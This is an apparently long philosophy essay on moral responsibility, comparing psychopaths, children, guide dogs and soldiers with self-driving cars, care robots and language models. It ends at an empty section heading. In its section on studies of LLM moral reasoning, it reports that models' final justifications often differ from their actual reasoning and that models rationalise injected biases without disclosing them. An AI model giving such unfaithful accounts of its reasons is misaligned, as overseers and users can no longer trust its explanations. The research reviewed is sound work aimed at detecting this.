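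In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to 10 psychopathic prisoners and 10 others, all charged with murder or manslaughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychopathic prisoners responded the same way to both kinds of wrong, while the others answered much as ordinary adults do. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not really have moral concepts.

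Someone who thinks of hitting as just another broken rule should say that a teacher could permit it, but Blair's psychopathic prisoners made the opposite mistake and tended to say that nobody could permit any rule to be broken. Blair thought they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, mentions another explanation, that they regard every rule as a moral one.

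Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012, *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*) tried to remove the incentive to look reformed. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts and told them that half were wrong whatever the rules said. The prisoners had to sort the acts into the two kinds, so they could not impress the researchers by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some parts of the psychopathy checklist did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

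Levy objects that Blair asked prisoners what they thought, whereas the new forced-choice design in effect required them to say what most people think. An anthropologist can sort a village's taboos correctly without believing in any of them. The prisoners also knew how many acts belonged in each category, which helps a good guesser. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and prisoners with the most marked emotional deficits did worse. The objection seems right, but it only weakens the evidence for moral knowledge and provides none against it.

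Later work has mostly found small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

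These studies did not use Turiel's task. In many of them, participants judged whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train, and Marshall and colleagues coded a yes as the psychopathic answer. Many kind people also say yes, after some thought, because they want to save more lives. We can therefore learn little about who understands harm from a weak correlation on this question.

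Studies that asked more specific questions have found clearer differences. Suppose a woman puts what she thinks is sugar into a friend's coffee and it poisons him. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 other offenders and found that the psychopathic ones judged accidental harms like this more permissible. One explanation is that the victim's suffering affects most people's judgement even when the harm was unintended, but affects psychopaths' judgement less.

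Cardinale and Marsh found in three studies that psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but made little difference to judgements about injuring them (*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, 2015). They suggest that earlier results were inconsistent because physical harm is an imperfect proxy for distress. A bruise is easy to recognise and everyone has heard that causing one is wrong, but a person who thinks little of fear finds it harder to see why frightening someone is wrong. Levy quotes a convicted rapist who said he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant.

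Knowing a standard is also different from accepting it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an online study that asked some participants what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect both people's own standards and their knowledge of society's. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether certain sacrifices were acceptable and whether they would make them. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to make the sacrifices but no more likely to call them acceptable. This fits an old suspicion that psychopaths know what is wrong but don't care, though most of these students were presumably not psychopaths and the choices were hypothetical.

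### Whether we should blame them

Marshall and colleagues note that the American legal system normally holds psychopaths responsible, although many lay people think psychopaths have no moral sense. If the argument that responsibility requires grasping harm is right, people who believe this will want to excuse psychopaths. The legal practice is only a limited problem for the argument, because courts also want to keep dangerous people away from everyone else.

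The argument that avoiding harm is enough fits our practice of blaming people no better. Levy cites evidence that many psychopaths can hardly restrain a passing impulse, so blame may do as little to improve their conduct as it does for the paralysed drunk driver. Yet few of us would stop blaming a murderer because blame wouldn't improve the murderer's conduct.

In earlier work, Levy argued that psychopaths lack the knowledge blame requires, because they see hurting someone, like double-parking, as merely against the rules. Heidi Maibom replied that knowing an act is against the rules is enough for responsibility, and Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols pointed out that we do blame people who break merely conventional rules. The reply is that breaking a convention often matters for moral reasons. A man who jumps a queue wrongs the people who were counting on their turn. If he cannot see why their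 annoyance matters, he is more like someone who wears brown shoes with a black suit than like an ordinary queue-jumper.

In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy also argues that some psychopaths deserve less blame even if they have moral knowledge. Killing a person is worse than killing most animals partly because it destroys the plans that shaped the person's life. Many psychopaths are bad at imagining their own past and future. One prisoner said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these. Levy argues that someone who barely understands what it is to have plans cannot intend to destroy another person's. His intention is closer to ours when we hurt an animal, so he deserves correspondingly less blame. Levy concedes that the argument applies to only some psychopaths, since others plan well enough to succeed in business.

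One of the prisoners Levy quotes felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy takes this as a sign that the man did not understand what a person is. Many readers will think his indifference makes him more blameworthy, and the philosopher Matthew Talbert has defended something like that reaction. On Talbert's view, a psychopath can weigh reasons and knows that his victim objects, but gives her objection no weight. Talbert considers this contempt, which she can fittingly resent even if he was never capable of anything better.

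Whether Levy or Talbert is right depends on whether someone can disregard a reason he is unable to recognise. A man disregards a drowning stranger if he sees her and walks on because he is late for lunch, but not if he mistakes her for a log. The psychopath is somewhere between these cases, since he sees that a person is in trouble but perhaps not why it matters. Talbert's view seems more plausible the more the psychopath understands about what his victim wants and why.

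Gary Watson and David Shoemaker take a position between fully blaming psychopaths and fully excusing them. They hold that a psychopath's cruelty is really his, so his victim can fairly call him cruel. But holding him to account also involves demanding that he take her seriously, and they doubt that he can understand that demand. Shoemaker reached his view without relying on Blair's experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his objection that the experiment depended partly on how serious each wrong seemed. When two other researchers matched moral and conventional wrongs for seriousness, ordinary children no longer told them apart.

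These philosophers could all agree that a car that brakes for pedestrians is not blameworthy, so their dispute makes little difference to present machines. They would disagree about a machine that understood people's objections, weighed them against its goal and dismissed them without ever having been able to care. That machine might be blameworthy by Talbert's reasoning, but would be largely excused by Levy's.

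### Rules without understanding

Four other cases have different combinations of the five capacities that make up a grasp of harm. The table's entries are rough, and those for the toddler and the dog are partly guesses.

| | Labels harm | Predicts it | Explains why it is bad | Treats it as a reason | Feels concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic offender | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Little |
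| Toddler of two | Sometimes | A little | No | Beginning to | Often |
| Guide dog | No | Some dangers | No | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Obedient soldier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could, but does not | Not as a motive |
| Huckleberry Finn | Yes | Yes | Not in moral terms | Yes | Yes |

A two-year-old whose parents have taught her not to hit is much like a machine with a protected category. On the view that avoiding harm is enough, she has what she needs once she reliably stops hitting, and she might even count as responsible by Gogoshin's standard of reliable compliance. This conflicts with the argument from grasping harm. Her parents act as if both views were partly right. They scold her when she hits and praise her when she is gentle, because this works, but nobody still resents her for hitting a week later.

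By their fourth birthday, most children say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Turiel's experiments on this counted against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that until about six, children understand "wrong" as little more than "likely to be punished". If he had been right, young children would be good models of a machine trained on penalties. Four-year-olds are still not fully responsible, so responsibility must take more than seeing why hitting is wrong. They also need self-control and some grasp of consequences beyond the next few minutes.

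We can apply Turiel's question to a machine by changing its instructions. If an engineer sets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian to zero, a car that brakes for pedestrians only because of that penalty will stop braking for them. A four-year-old who hears that hitting is allowed today still knows that it hurts. The car would keep braking if the engineer locked the penalty so that nobody could change it, but this would show only that the lock worked.

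Edward Royzman and two colleagues, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that evolution gave humans something like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a built-in prohibition on harming people that orders cannot override. If they are right, we should not dismiss a machine's sensitivity to protected categories just because it is built in. But the prohibition they describe applies to whatever affects other people's welfare, while the one in most machines applies to whatever looks like a pedestrian.

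Guide dogs also refuse some orders. Trainers teach them to stay put when the handler says "forward" and a car is coming. In people, we often take this kind of refusal as a sign of conscience. The dog is probably responding to moving vehicles as it was trained to, perhaps with some attachment to the handler, and it does not understand how a fractured skull would affect the handler's job.

The guide dog is a strong case for the claim that training can substitute for moral responsibility in conduct, because a blind man trusts the dog with his life every day and usually stays safe. If the dog fails, nobody thinks it owes him an apology, as the argument from grasping harm implies. But the man also listens to the traffic, decides where to cross, and notices when the dog seems tired or distracted. His understanding of the danger makes up for much that the dog's training left out.

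The obedient soldier has the understanding the dog lacks but does not use it. Suppose two soldiers at a checkpoint hold fire as a family drives towards them. One does not want to hurt the children, and the other is following an order to spare civilians. They act the same way until a new officer tells them to shoot at every car. Then the first soldier hesitates or refuses, and the second shoots.

The argument that avoiding harm is enough applies well to the second soldier before noon. An army might even prefer him, since a soldier who cares deeply about people also cares about his friends and may take revenge for them. But we would give him little moral credit for sparing the family, and we would blame him for killing them later. Many legal systems likewise do not accept an order as a complete defence when the act is plainly criminal.

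The soldier, like the motorist who thinks only of his insurance premium, could have responded to a better reason. A weapon with the same orders behaves as he does before and after noon, but it can't respond to better reasons. It also has no chance of refusing its orders, while there was at least a small chance that the soldier would.

### Understanding without the rule

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* reverses the obedient soldier's situation. Huck, a boy from a slaveholding town, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. His conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says white. Later he writes to tell the owner where Jim is, then tears up the letter,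 expecting to go to hell for it.

In 1974, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He thought all the arguments Huck could produce supported turning Jim in, and that Huck had only his feelings against it. Bennett concluded that people should sometimes let sympathy correct their principles, but he also thought they need principles because sympathy can fail or mislead.

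Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. On her reading, his days on the raft have made him see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in, even though he could not state it as a reason and would deny that it was a good one. He acts for the reason that makes his act right, without knowing that it makes the act right. She thinks this makes him praiseworthy, and most readers seem to agree.

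Levy describes a psychopath in a situation like Huck's, a man who fails to help hunt down an escaped slave because the local rules mean nothing to him. From the hunters' point of view, he and Huck do the same thing. We praise only Huck, because only Huck responds to what capture would mean for the escaped man.

Someone who thinks avoiding harm is enough can agree about Huck. She can say that "sensitivity to the right features" means sensitivity to the features that really matter, and that Jim's being a person was one of them. But nobody had taught Huck to treat it as one. His upbringing gave him a protected category that left Jim out, and he protected Jim anyway. If a machine's designers left some group of people out of the protected category, the machine would go on leaving them out, and if it started protecting them, its engineers would probably report a fault.

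Huck is also a problem for demanding accounts of moral understanding. Alison Hills's list includes being able to explain why an act is wrong, and Huck's explanations are all mistaken. If he still grasped what capture would do to Jim, an agent can grasp harm without being able to explain well why it is wrong. That would lower the requirement for machines a little, since we could not rule one out just because it explained itself badly. It would also make fluent explanation weaker evidence of understanding, because Huck's neighbours could have explained at length why he ought to hand Jim over.

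### What else these beings have in common

The toddler, the dog and the psychopath all have interests of their own, but nobody has identified any that a car has. This difference may affect our reactions more than it first appears. We go easy on the toddler partly because we are fond of her and don't want to upset her. We thank the dog because it seems to enjoy being thanked. A court can make a psychopath's life worse, so his victim's family may feel that a sentence has achieved something even if he never understands what he did. Differences in understanding might explain some of these reactions, but so might the fact that each of these beings has something to gain or lose.

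Psychopaths are also an imperfect guide to how a machine without concern for people would behave, because they have interests of their own. A psychopath who robs an old woman wants her money, and his lack of concern is dangerous partly because it leaves strong desires unchecked. A car that brakes for her has no such desires, but this is only partly reassuring, since a machine may still harm people in pursuit of a goal that someone gave it. These studies also sampled people imprisoned for what they had done, so psychopaths who never hurt anyone were much less likely to be included.

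To find out whether understanding or vulnerability explains our reactions, we would need someone who fully understood harm but could not be harmed, and no such being is known. Psychopaths are sometimes cited as the closest example of the opposite, a being that can suffer but cannot understand suffering, yet even they seem to understand a good deal. Our judgments about people and dogs are therefore weak evidence about a machine that can neither understand harm nor suffer it.

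## Whether better training can close the gap between category and harm

A guide dog keeps a blind man safe partly because the man understands dangers that the dog's training left out. Engineers who want a machine to protect people without a human partner like him can use better sensors and more examples to reduce its mistakes in applying its categories. They can also train it so broadly that it no longer depends on a list of categories, which addresses harms the list leaves out. Either approach might produce a machine that protects people as well as one that understands harm.

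### Three ways to leave someone unprotected

A car with a good rule about pedestrians may fail to detect one in heavy rain. A category can also be too narrow. A warehouse robot that stops for anyone standing or walking may run over an electrician lying under a conveyor belt, because its designers did not think of people lying down. And a machine can recognise someone correctly but hurt her in a way its rule does not cover. A hospital robot that never bumps into patients may bring a biscuit containing nuts to a patient who is allergic to them.

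Better sensors reduce only missed detections. Suppose that 100,000 people cross the road in front of a car whose protected category covers 98% of them, and that the car detects 99.9% of the people it covers. The category leaves out 2,000 people and the detector misses 98 of the others, so the rule fails to protect 2,098. Perfect detection would protect the 98 but not the 2,000. Widening the category to cover 99% of people, with the same detector, would reduce the total to 1,099, which protects about ten times as many additional people as perfect detection would.

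If 1% of the people the car recognises face a danger that its rule does not cover, that adds 979 people to the original 2,098, leaving about 3.1% unprotected.

These percentages are invented, and a person the rule fails to protect will not necessarily be hit, since the car may brake for any large object or the person may jump out of the way. But the example shows why a high detection score is limited evidence of safety. Engineers usually measure detection on pictures that people have labelled according to somebody's definition of a pedestrian. If that definition leaves out the electrician, the detector can score 100% without ever detecting him.

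A driver who fully understands harm can still do worse than the car. If she is looking at her phone during 5% of the crossings, she leaves 5,000 people unprotected, so a machine can beat her on average without understanding harm. But her lapses affect whoever happens to be crossing. The 2,000 people outside the car's category are the same people every day, and every car in the fleet that runs the same software will fail them.

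### What an average detection rate hides

Missed detections can also be spread unevenly across groups. A detection rate of 99.9% means 100 misses among 100,000 pedestrians. Suppose one group makes up 2% of the pedestrians and accounts for 60 of the misses. The detector then misses 3% of that group and only 0.04% of everyone else, so members of the group are more than 70 times as likely to be missed. The overall rate doesn't show this disparity, because it would still be 99.9% if the misses were spread evenly.

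The American disability-rights organisation DREDF (2022) says that recent research has identified potential bias in self-driving cars' pedestrian-detection algorithms, and that facial recognition is less accurate for people with darker skin. The second finding is weaker evidence about cars, because recognising a face is a different task from detecting a person in the road, and a car may have radar or laser scanners as well as cameras. Still, both tasks often depend on classifiers trained on pictures, and a camera has less contrast to work with when a dark figure crosses an unlit street. Children are another group to check, since they are short and parked cars hide them easily. A manufacturer that wanted to know whom its cars protect would therefore measure detection separately by age, skin tone and lighting.

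In *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, published in a Canadian transport magazine in 2017, Jutta Treviranus doubted that machines would understand her friend Adam any better than strangers do. Adam has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, faster than most people walk, craning his neck to see where he is going. His path can look erratic, and at junctions he risks a well-meaning stranger deciding that he is confused or drunk, grabbing the chair and pushing him back onto the pavement.

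DREDF describes a similar case in which a researcher tested a model on images of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair, using her feet. The system failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should drive on through the junction, where it would have hit her. The two accounts probably come from the same source, although the friend is a man in one and a woman in the other. DREDF calls the evidence anecdotal. One test is weak evidence of how often such systems fail and no evidence of how cars on the road today would respond to her, but the failure is believable.

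It is hard to say whether this was a missed detection or a category that was too narrow. The designers surely meant "person" to include wheelchair users, so by their definition the system missed one. But a trained classifier has no definition apart from its examples, and if those showed only people who walk or roll forwards, its category in effect left her out. Adding more pictures of wheelchair users, the obvious remedy, could make things worse if nearly all of them face the way they are going. The classifier would recognise her, but the prediction program might predict, with more confidence than before, that she will move in the wrong direction.

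The strangers who grab Adam's chair also misjudge him, even though they know what it is to be hurt. But a driver who mistook him for a drunk would still not drive into him, because drunks can be hurt too. Someone who understands harm can often mislabel a person without making him much less safe, which gives her a margin for error that a machine with a single category lacks.

That margin does not make human drivers safe. CityLab's *Wheelchair Users Are More Likely to Be Killed in Traffic* (2015) reports Georgetown University research that found pedestrians in wheelchairs were a third more likely than the general public to be killed in a road accident. Nearly all the drivers involved presumably understood what a collision would do. They may not have seen someone sitting below the height of a car bonnet, or the victims may have been less likely to survive their injuries. Police reports often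 leave out whether the victim used a wheelchair, so the figure is uncertain. A self-driving car could understand nothing about Adam and still protect him better than these drivers do, provided someone had thought to include him.

### Harms outside the rule

Even if a machine could identify everyone in a protected category, it would not know all the ways to hurt them. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, asks how a robot could recognise harm. Her example is Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. The rule seems to be about immediate physical safety, but a robot's actions could also injure someone years later, or cause distress or trauma that no camera would detect.

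Sharkey is especially concerned about robots that look after children and old people. Suppose a robot looks after an old man and has a rule against letting him fall. It recognises him every time, and it keeps him from falling by discouraging him from going out. After a year the robot has followed its rule perfectly and he has no bruises, but his legs are weaker and he has lost touch with his friends.

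Adding a rule about loneliness would help this man but not a patient with a different problem. A machine could instead learn its principles from cases. Sharkey describes MedEthEx, a program by Susan and Michael Anderson and a colleague that dealt with patients who refuse a recommended treatment. It derived its principle from cases that people had already judged: a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or lose a large benefit. A small humanoid robot used a related program to decide whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a refusal.

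Nobody had written that principle into the program, so MedEthEx went beyond its instructions. But its designers had chosen the considerations it weighed, such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy, and it learned only how to balance them. It could not learn that a biscuit was dangerous. Sharkey reports that James Moor expected the main obstacle to explicit ethical agents to be their lack of common sense and knowledge of the world, since a robot needs knowledge of possible harms to avoid causing them.

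### Performance and competence

Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, contain much of the knowledge that MedEthEx lacked. If asked whether to give a nut biscuit to a patient with a nut allergy, such a model will almost certainly advise against it, although nobody wrote a rule for that case. It will also explain why loneliness is bad for an old man. It therefore appears to have gone beyond listed categories.

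Whether a machine grasps harm depends on its moral competence, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish from moral performance. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Suppose two pharmacists refuse to sell a customer two medicines together. One knows that the combination could stop his heart, and the other refuses because a warning appeared on her till. They perform equally well while the till works, but if it breaks down, only the first still has a reason to refuse.

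Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the main difficulty in telling moral understanding from imitation. A language model can imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, and nothing in the way these models work guarantees that the process behind a good answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. A model's good answers are weak evidence of understanding because its training text contains many examples of good moral reasoning that it could copy.

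Coherent, responsive or emotional language can also give the observer an impression of a mind, whether or not there is enough evidence for one. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this impression and compare it to seeing faces in clouds. They add that the impression is not always mistaken. Even so, a moving paragraph about an old man's loneliness should count as little evidence of a mind by itself.

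Most tests have not tried to solve this problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, say that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements, which measures performance. Some evaluations do examine the reasons a model gives. But *Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers evaluate machine ethics, reports Snoswell and colleagues' finding that these usually check for consistency or invented facts, or ask someone to rate the answer. They do not test whether the reasons support the decision. *Position* also warns that researchers often use tests of a model's values as a proxy for its competence with moral norms. This is similar to the machines' own use of human shape as a shortcut.

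### How much models know about harm

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports one of the more optimistic results. It re-examines MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with marking schemes written by professional philosophers. Each scheme lists 10 to 30 things a good analysis should do, such as considering everyone the decision affects. When the benchmark's creators marked leading models' discussions of the dilemmas against these lists, the models got only about 60 to 75% of the marks.

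Zhu and Lazar thought it was unfair to compare the philosophers' lists of considerations with the models' essays, because nobody puts everything relevant into an essay. So they had the models list considerations too, and used another AI system to check how much of each human list appeared in the model's list. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included between 83.6 and 89.0% of the human content, compared with 68 to 72% for the same models' essays.

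That is strong evidence that the models can identify the considerations people find relevant, but it may be weaker evidence of how well they reason. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored only 53.5%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge. Alternatively, listing considerations may be too easy a task to separate good reasoners from poor ones. A longer list also tends to include more of someone else's points.

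Zhu and Lazar then looked at what each side had left out, using the 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. Even there, the models had more than twice as many unique considerations as the philosophers. But points about consequences, harm or benefit, which matter most here, were almost evenly divided, with 917 found only in the human lists and 878 only in the models' lists. Much of the models' surplus was advice on how to approach the problem, such as separating facts from assumptions. The philosophers more often added consequences specific to the case, such as the effect of a decision on somebody's career.

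The essay scores were low partly because of how the philosophers worded their criteria. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human criteria were more specific than MoReBench's own instructions allowed. After GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions and another model reviewed them, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. The correction is fair for a test, but it removes some of what a person in trouble would care about. A criterion about effects on the family is easier to satisfy than one about the harm to a daughter who would have to give up her job to nurse her father.

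Zhu and Lazar caution that their results concern structured, written dilemmas and do not show whether a model reaches its judgement for the right sort of reasons.

### Whether the stated reasons drive the choice

Kasat, Singh and colleagues come closer to that further question in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026). They put six classic dilemmas to 13 models and collected more than 600 answers. AI judges placed each answer on Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning, which runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. They placed 86% of the models' answers in the top two stages. Only about a fifth of human adults reason at those stages, while about half reason at the fourth, where people appeal to rules and social order.

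The models' reasons broadly matched their choices, with a statistical association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The gap between reasons and choices was smallest in two large models trained to reason at length before answering. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches a model how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally underlies it.

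The evidence for this is suggestive but has a weakness. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can make the same choice at any stage. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. He might refuse because he fears prison, or because he thinks that everyone's property rights deserve respect. A refusal therefore doesn't indicate a stage, and it is unclear what it means for a model to combine a high-stage reason with a low-stage choice. The high scores are also not very surprising, since a model trained on philosophy books can learn high-stage reasons without maturing as a person does.

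The two studies are compatible, because a machine could describe the right behaviour and still fail to follow it, just as a surgeon can write out a complete safety checklist from memory and still skip half of it in the operating theatre. Zhu and Lazar tested something like the ability to describe the right behaviour, and Kasat and colleagues tried to find out whether machines act on it.

Henselmans and his colleagues examined the link between reasons and decisions more directly. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer, and separated the reasoning a model produced before its verdict from the justification it gave afterwards. They then asked follow-up questions based on the model's argument. If the argument relied on consequences, for example, they asked how likely those consequences were. Two AI judges scored the defences, and people settled disagreements about whether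 a defence had failed.

The models did well. Judges found a failure in 18.2% of the scored defences, and outright contradiction or abandonment of the original argument in only 2.1%. The usual weakness was hedging, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. Henselmans and his colleagues conclude that, on these dilemmas, the strongest version of the facsimile worry is wrong, since the arguments did not collapse under questioning. But they also cite evidence that frontier models are now more persuasive than well-prepared human debaters, so a good defence may show only that the model is skilled at arguing.

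Their comparison of reasoning with justification is less reassuring. In the eight models whose reasoning they could analyse, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning on at least one dilemma in five. The switch was often towards arguments from consequences, which made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. A user who reads only the justification would think that harm played a larger part in the decision than the reasoning suggests.

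Some of these switches may be noise, because a single AI judge classified the type of argument in each text, and two models supplied only summaries of their reasoning. People also decide for one reason and give another. Even a model's written reasoning may mislead. Henselmans and his colleagues cite experiments in which researchers introduced a bias and the models rationalised it without mentioning it. The study gives good reason to distrust a model's explanation, but weaker reason to think that harm played no part in its decision.

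### When nobody points out what matters

In all these dilemmas, the important facts are already put into words. The car in the plywood case had no such description, and nothing in the scene showed that a person was behind the board. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the morally relevant features themselves. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary, people judged the models' moral reasoning to be as good as a human's or better under favourable conditions. But Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, report the study's other main finding, that models fail to pick out the relevant features when irrelevant detail surrounds them.

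Video is harder still. Zhu and Lazar describe EgoNormia, a 2025 test by Rezaei and colleagues that shows models first-person video and asks about the physical and social norms that apply. The best models that handle both images and text performed far below humans. A kitchen robot would have much the same view of a scene, and it must notice that a child is reaching for a pan before any knowledge about burns can help.

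Libert and his colleagues tested how models act rather than how they judge by giving nine of them control of a decision in three simulated jobs. In one, a model monitoring a chemical plant detected a leak but had instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent dealt with a confused elderly customer who had already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. The third involved a financial service and a customer's question about data. Both options in each job were defensible, so the researchers did not score which one a model chose. They used five levels of stakes and five wordings, and ran each combination 100 times.

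The models did respond to the size of the harm. As the leak grew from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, every model became more likely to intervene, leaving aside those that almost always intervened or almost always waited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost next to nothing, and in 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. A car that classifies everything as either a pedestrian or an obstacle could not adjust to the size of the harm in this way.

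But rewording the situation without changing any relevant fact sometimes mattered just as much. In the worst case, it changed how often a model made a decision by 99 percentage points, so the model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. The largest shift exceeded 50 points for eight of the nine models. A model's good record in one job also did not predict a good record in another.

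People are sensitive to wording too, and the experiment did not test any people for comparison. Three jobs are also a small sample, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, someone who understood what the leak would do to the school would not change her mind because an email described it in different words. A model that does so is not reliably applying its knowledge of harm, and that knowledge would do little to protect the people near the plant if the email happened to be worded the wrong way.

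Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite fault in the financial job, where it strongly favoured giving customers the information they asked for. It kept doing so even when the reason for disclosing had disappeared, after the legal team said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer said that he would rather read the policy online. A car that swerves to avoid a shop-window dummy makes a similar mistake, but this model had been told the new facts in plain language.

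### What would count as evidence of grasping harm

Good evidence would need to show that a machine responds correctly to new kinds of harm, and does so because of the harm. Suppose a warehouse robot carries a strong magnet, and some visitors, identified by blue badges, have a newly invented implant that a magnet would stop. Nobody gives the robot a rule, but somebody explains to it how the implant works. If the robot keeps its distance from people with badges, it may have understood the danger or learned to treat badge wearers as a new category. Testers can tell these explanations apart by varying the badge and the implant separately.

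| What the testers change | If the robot follows the badge | If the robot responds to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor still has a badge, but surgeons have removed her implant | Keeps away | Comes close |
| A visitor has left his badge at home and mentions his implant | Comes close | Keeps away |
| A manager rewords the explanation | May behave differently | Behaves as before |
| The magnet is switched off | Keeps away | Comes close |

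A robot that passed all of these tests would have done more than predict an injury, but a hired thug might pass them too. Testers would also have to find out whether the robot treats the injury as a reason to stay away from the visitor. They could offer it a faster route that passes close to the visitor, or remove its general instruction to keep visitors safe, and see whether it still stays away.

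The implant has to be new because training on much of the internet exposes a model to descriptions of most familiar dangers. The danger magnets pose to pacemakers, for instance, would be a poor test. Keeping the test new is difficult because developers can train the next model on any test that becomes public, and passing it then shows much less.

Behaviour alone may not reveal what drives the choice, so researchers would also like to look inside the model. If engineers could find the part that represents the danger to the implant and turn it off, the robot should start coming close. If it still kept its distance, something else must have been keeping it away. Henselmans and his colleagues say that researchers can trace some such causal links in smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict depends on the morally relevant considerations.

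A robot that passed every test would meet most of Semler's requirements for a moral agent, but not Véliz's requirement of feeling. The visitors might not care whether Semler or Véliz was right, but the tests would still matter to them in practice. A robot that responds to the harm is more likely to keep them safe when the next implant comes out, before anyone has designed a badge for it.

Sharkey thinks it is more responsible, for now, to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence and an understanding of the people around them. That seems right for a robot left alone with a toddler, where the possible harms are varied and a competent adult could do the job instead. It is less obviously right where the dangers are few and well known and the person the machine would replace is often tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

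## Who answers when the machine cannot

When a driver looking at his phone hits a pedestrian, her family can demand an explanation from him, and a court can punish him. A self-driving car might have avoided her, but when it does hit someone, it cannot answer for what it did. Substitution in accountability is the claim that this inability never leaves a gap in accountability. Every kind of machine described so far sometimes fails, so the claim depends on whether some person can fittingly answer for the failures.

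### Machines that change after they leave the factory

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts with the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines, which assigns it to whoever has control. The manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

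Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a toy robot dog that adjusts how it walks and discovers that galloping saves its battery. It gallops into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect it. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. Such machines learn by trial and error, so their mistakes are part of how they work and not necessarily signs of bad workmanship. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm these machines do.

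A company selling a toy that experiments with its own gait can predict that the toy will sometimes run into children, and can limit its speed, even if nobody could have predicted the gallop. Matthias grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn customers of the dangers, but he calls this a different point. For the injured child's parents, it is probably the main point, because they want to know who should have foreseen a collision. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds the user of such a machine responsible, like the driver with epilepsy, if she knew or should have known what kinds of accident could happen. It allows that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

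*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) objects to a similar proposal. It argues that knowingly taking a risk is not enough to make someone responsible for the outcome, since a man who goes on holiday knowing that he might be mugged is not responsible for being mugged. But the holidaymaker mostly risks his own wallet, whereas the toy company puts other people's children at risk, and the robot dog is not to blame in the way a mugger is.

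### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

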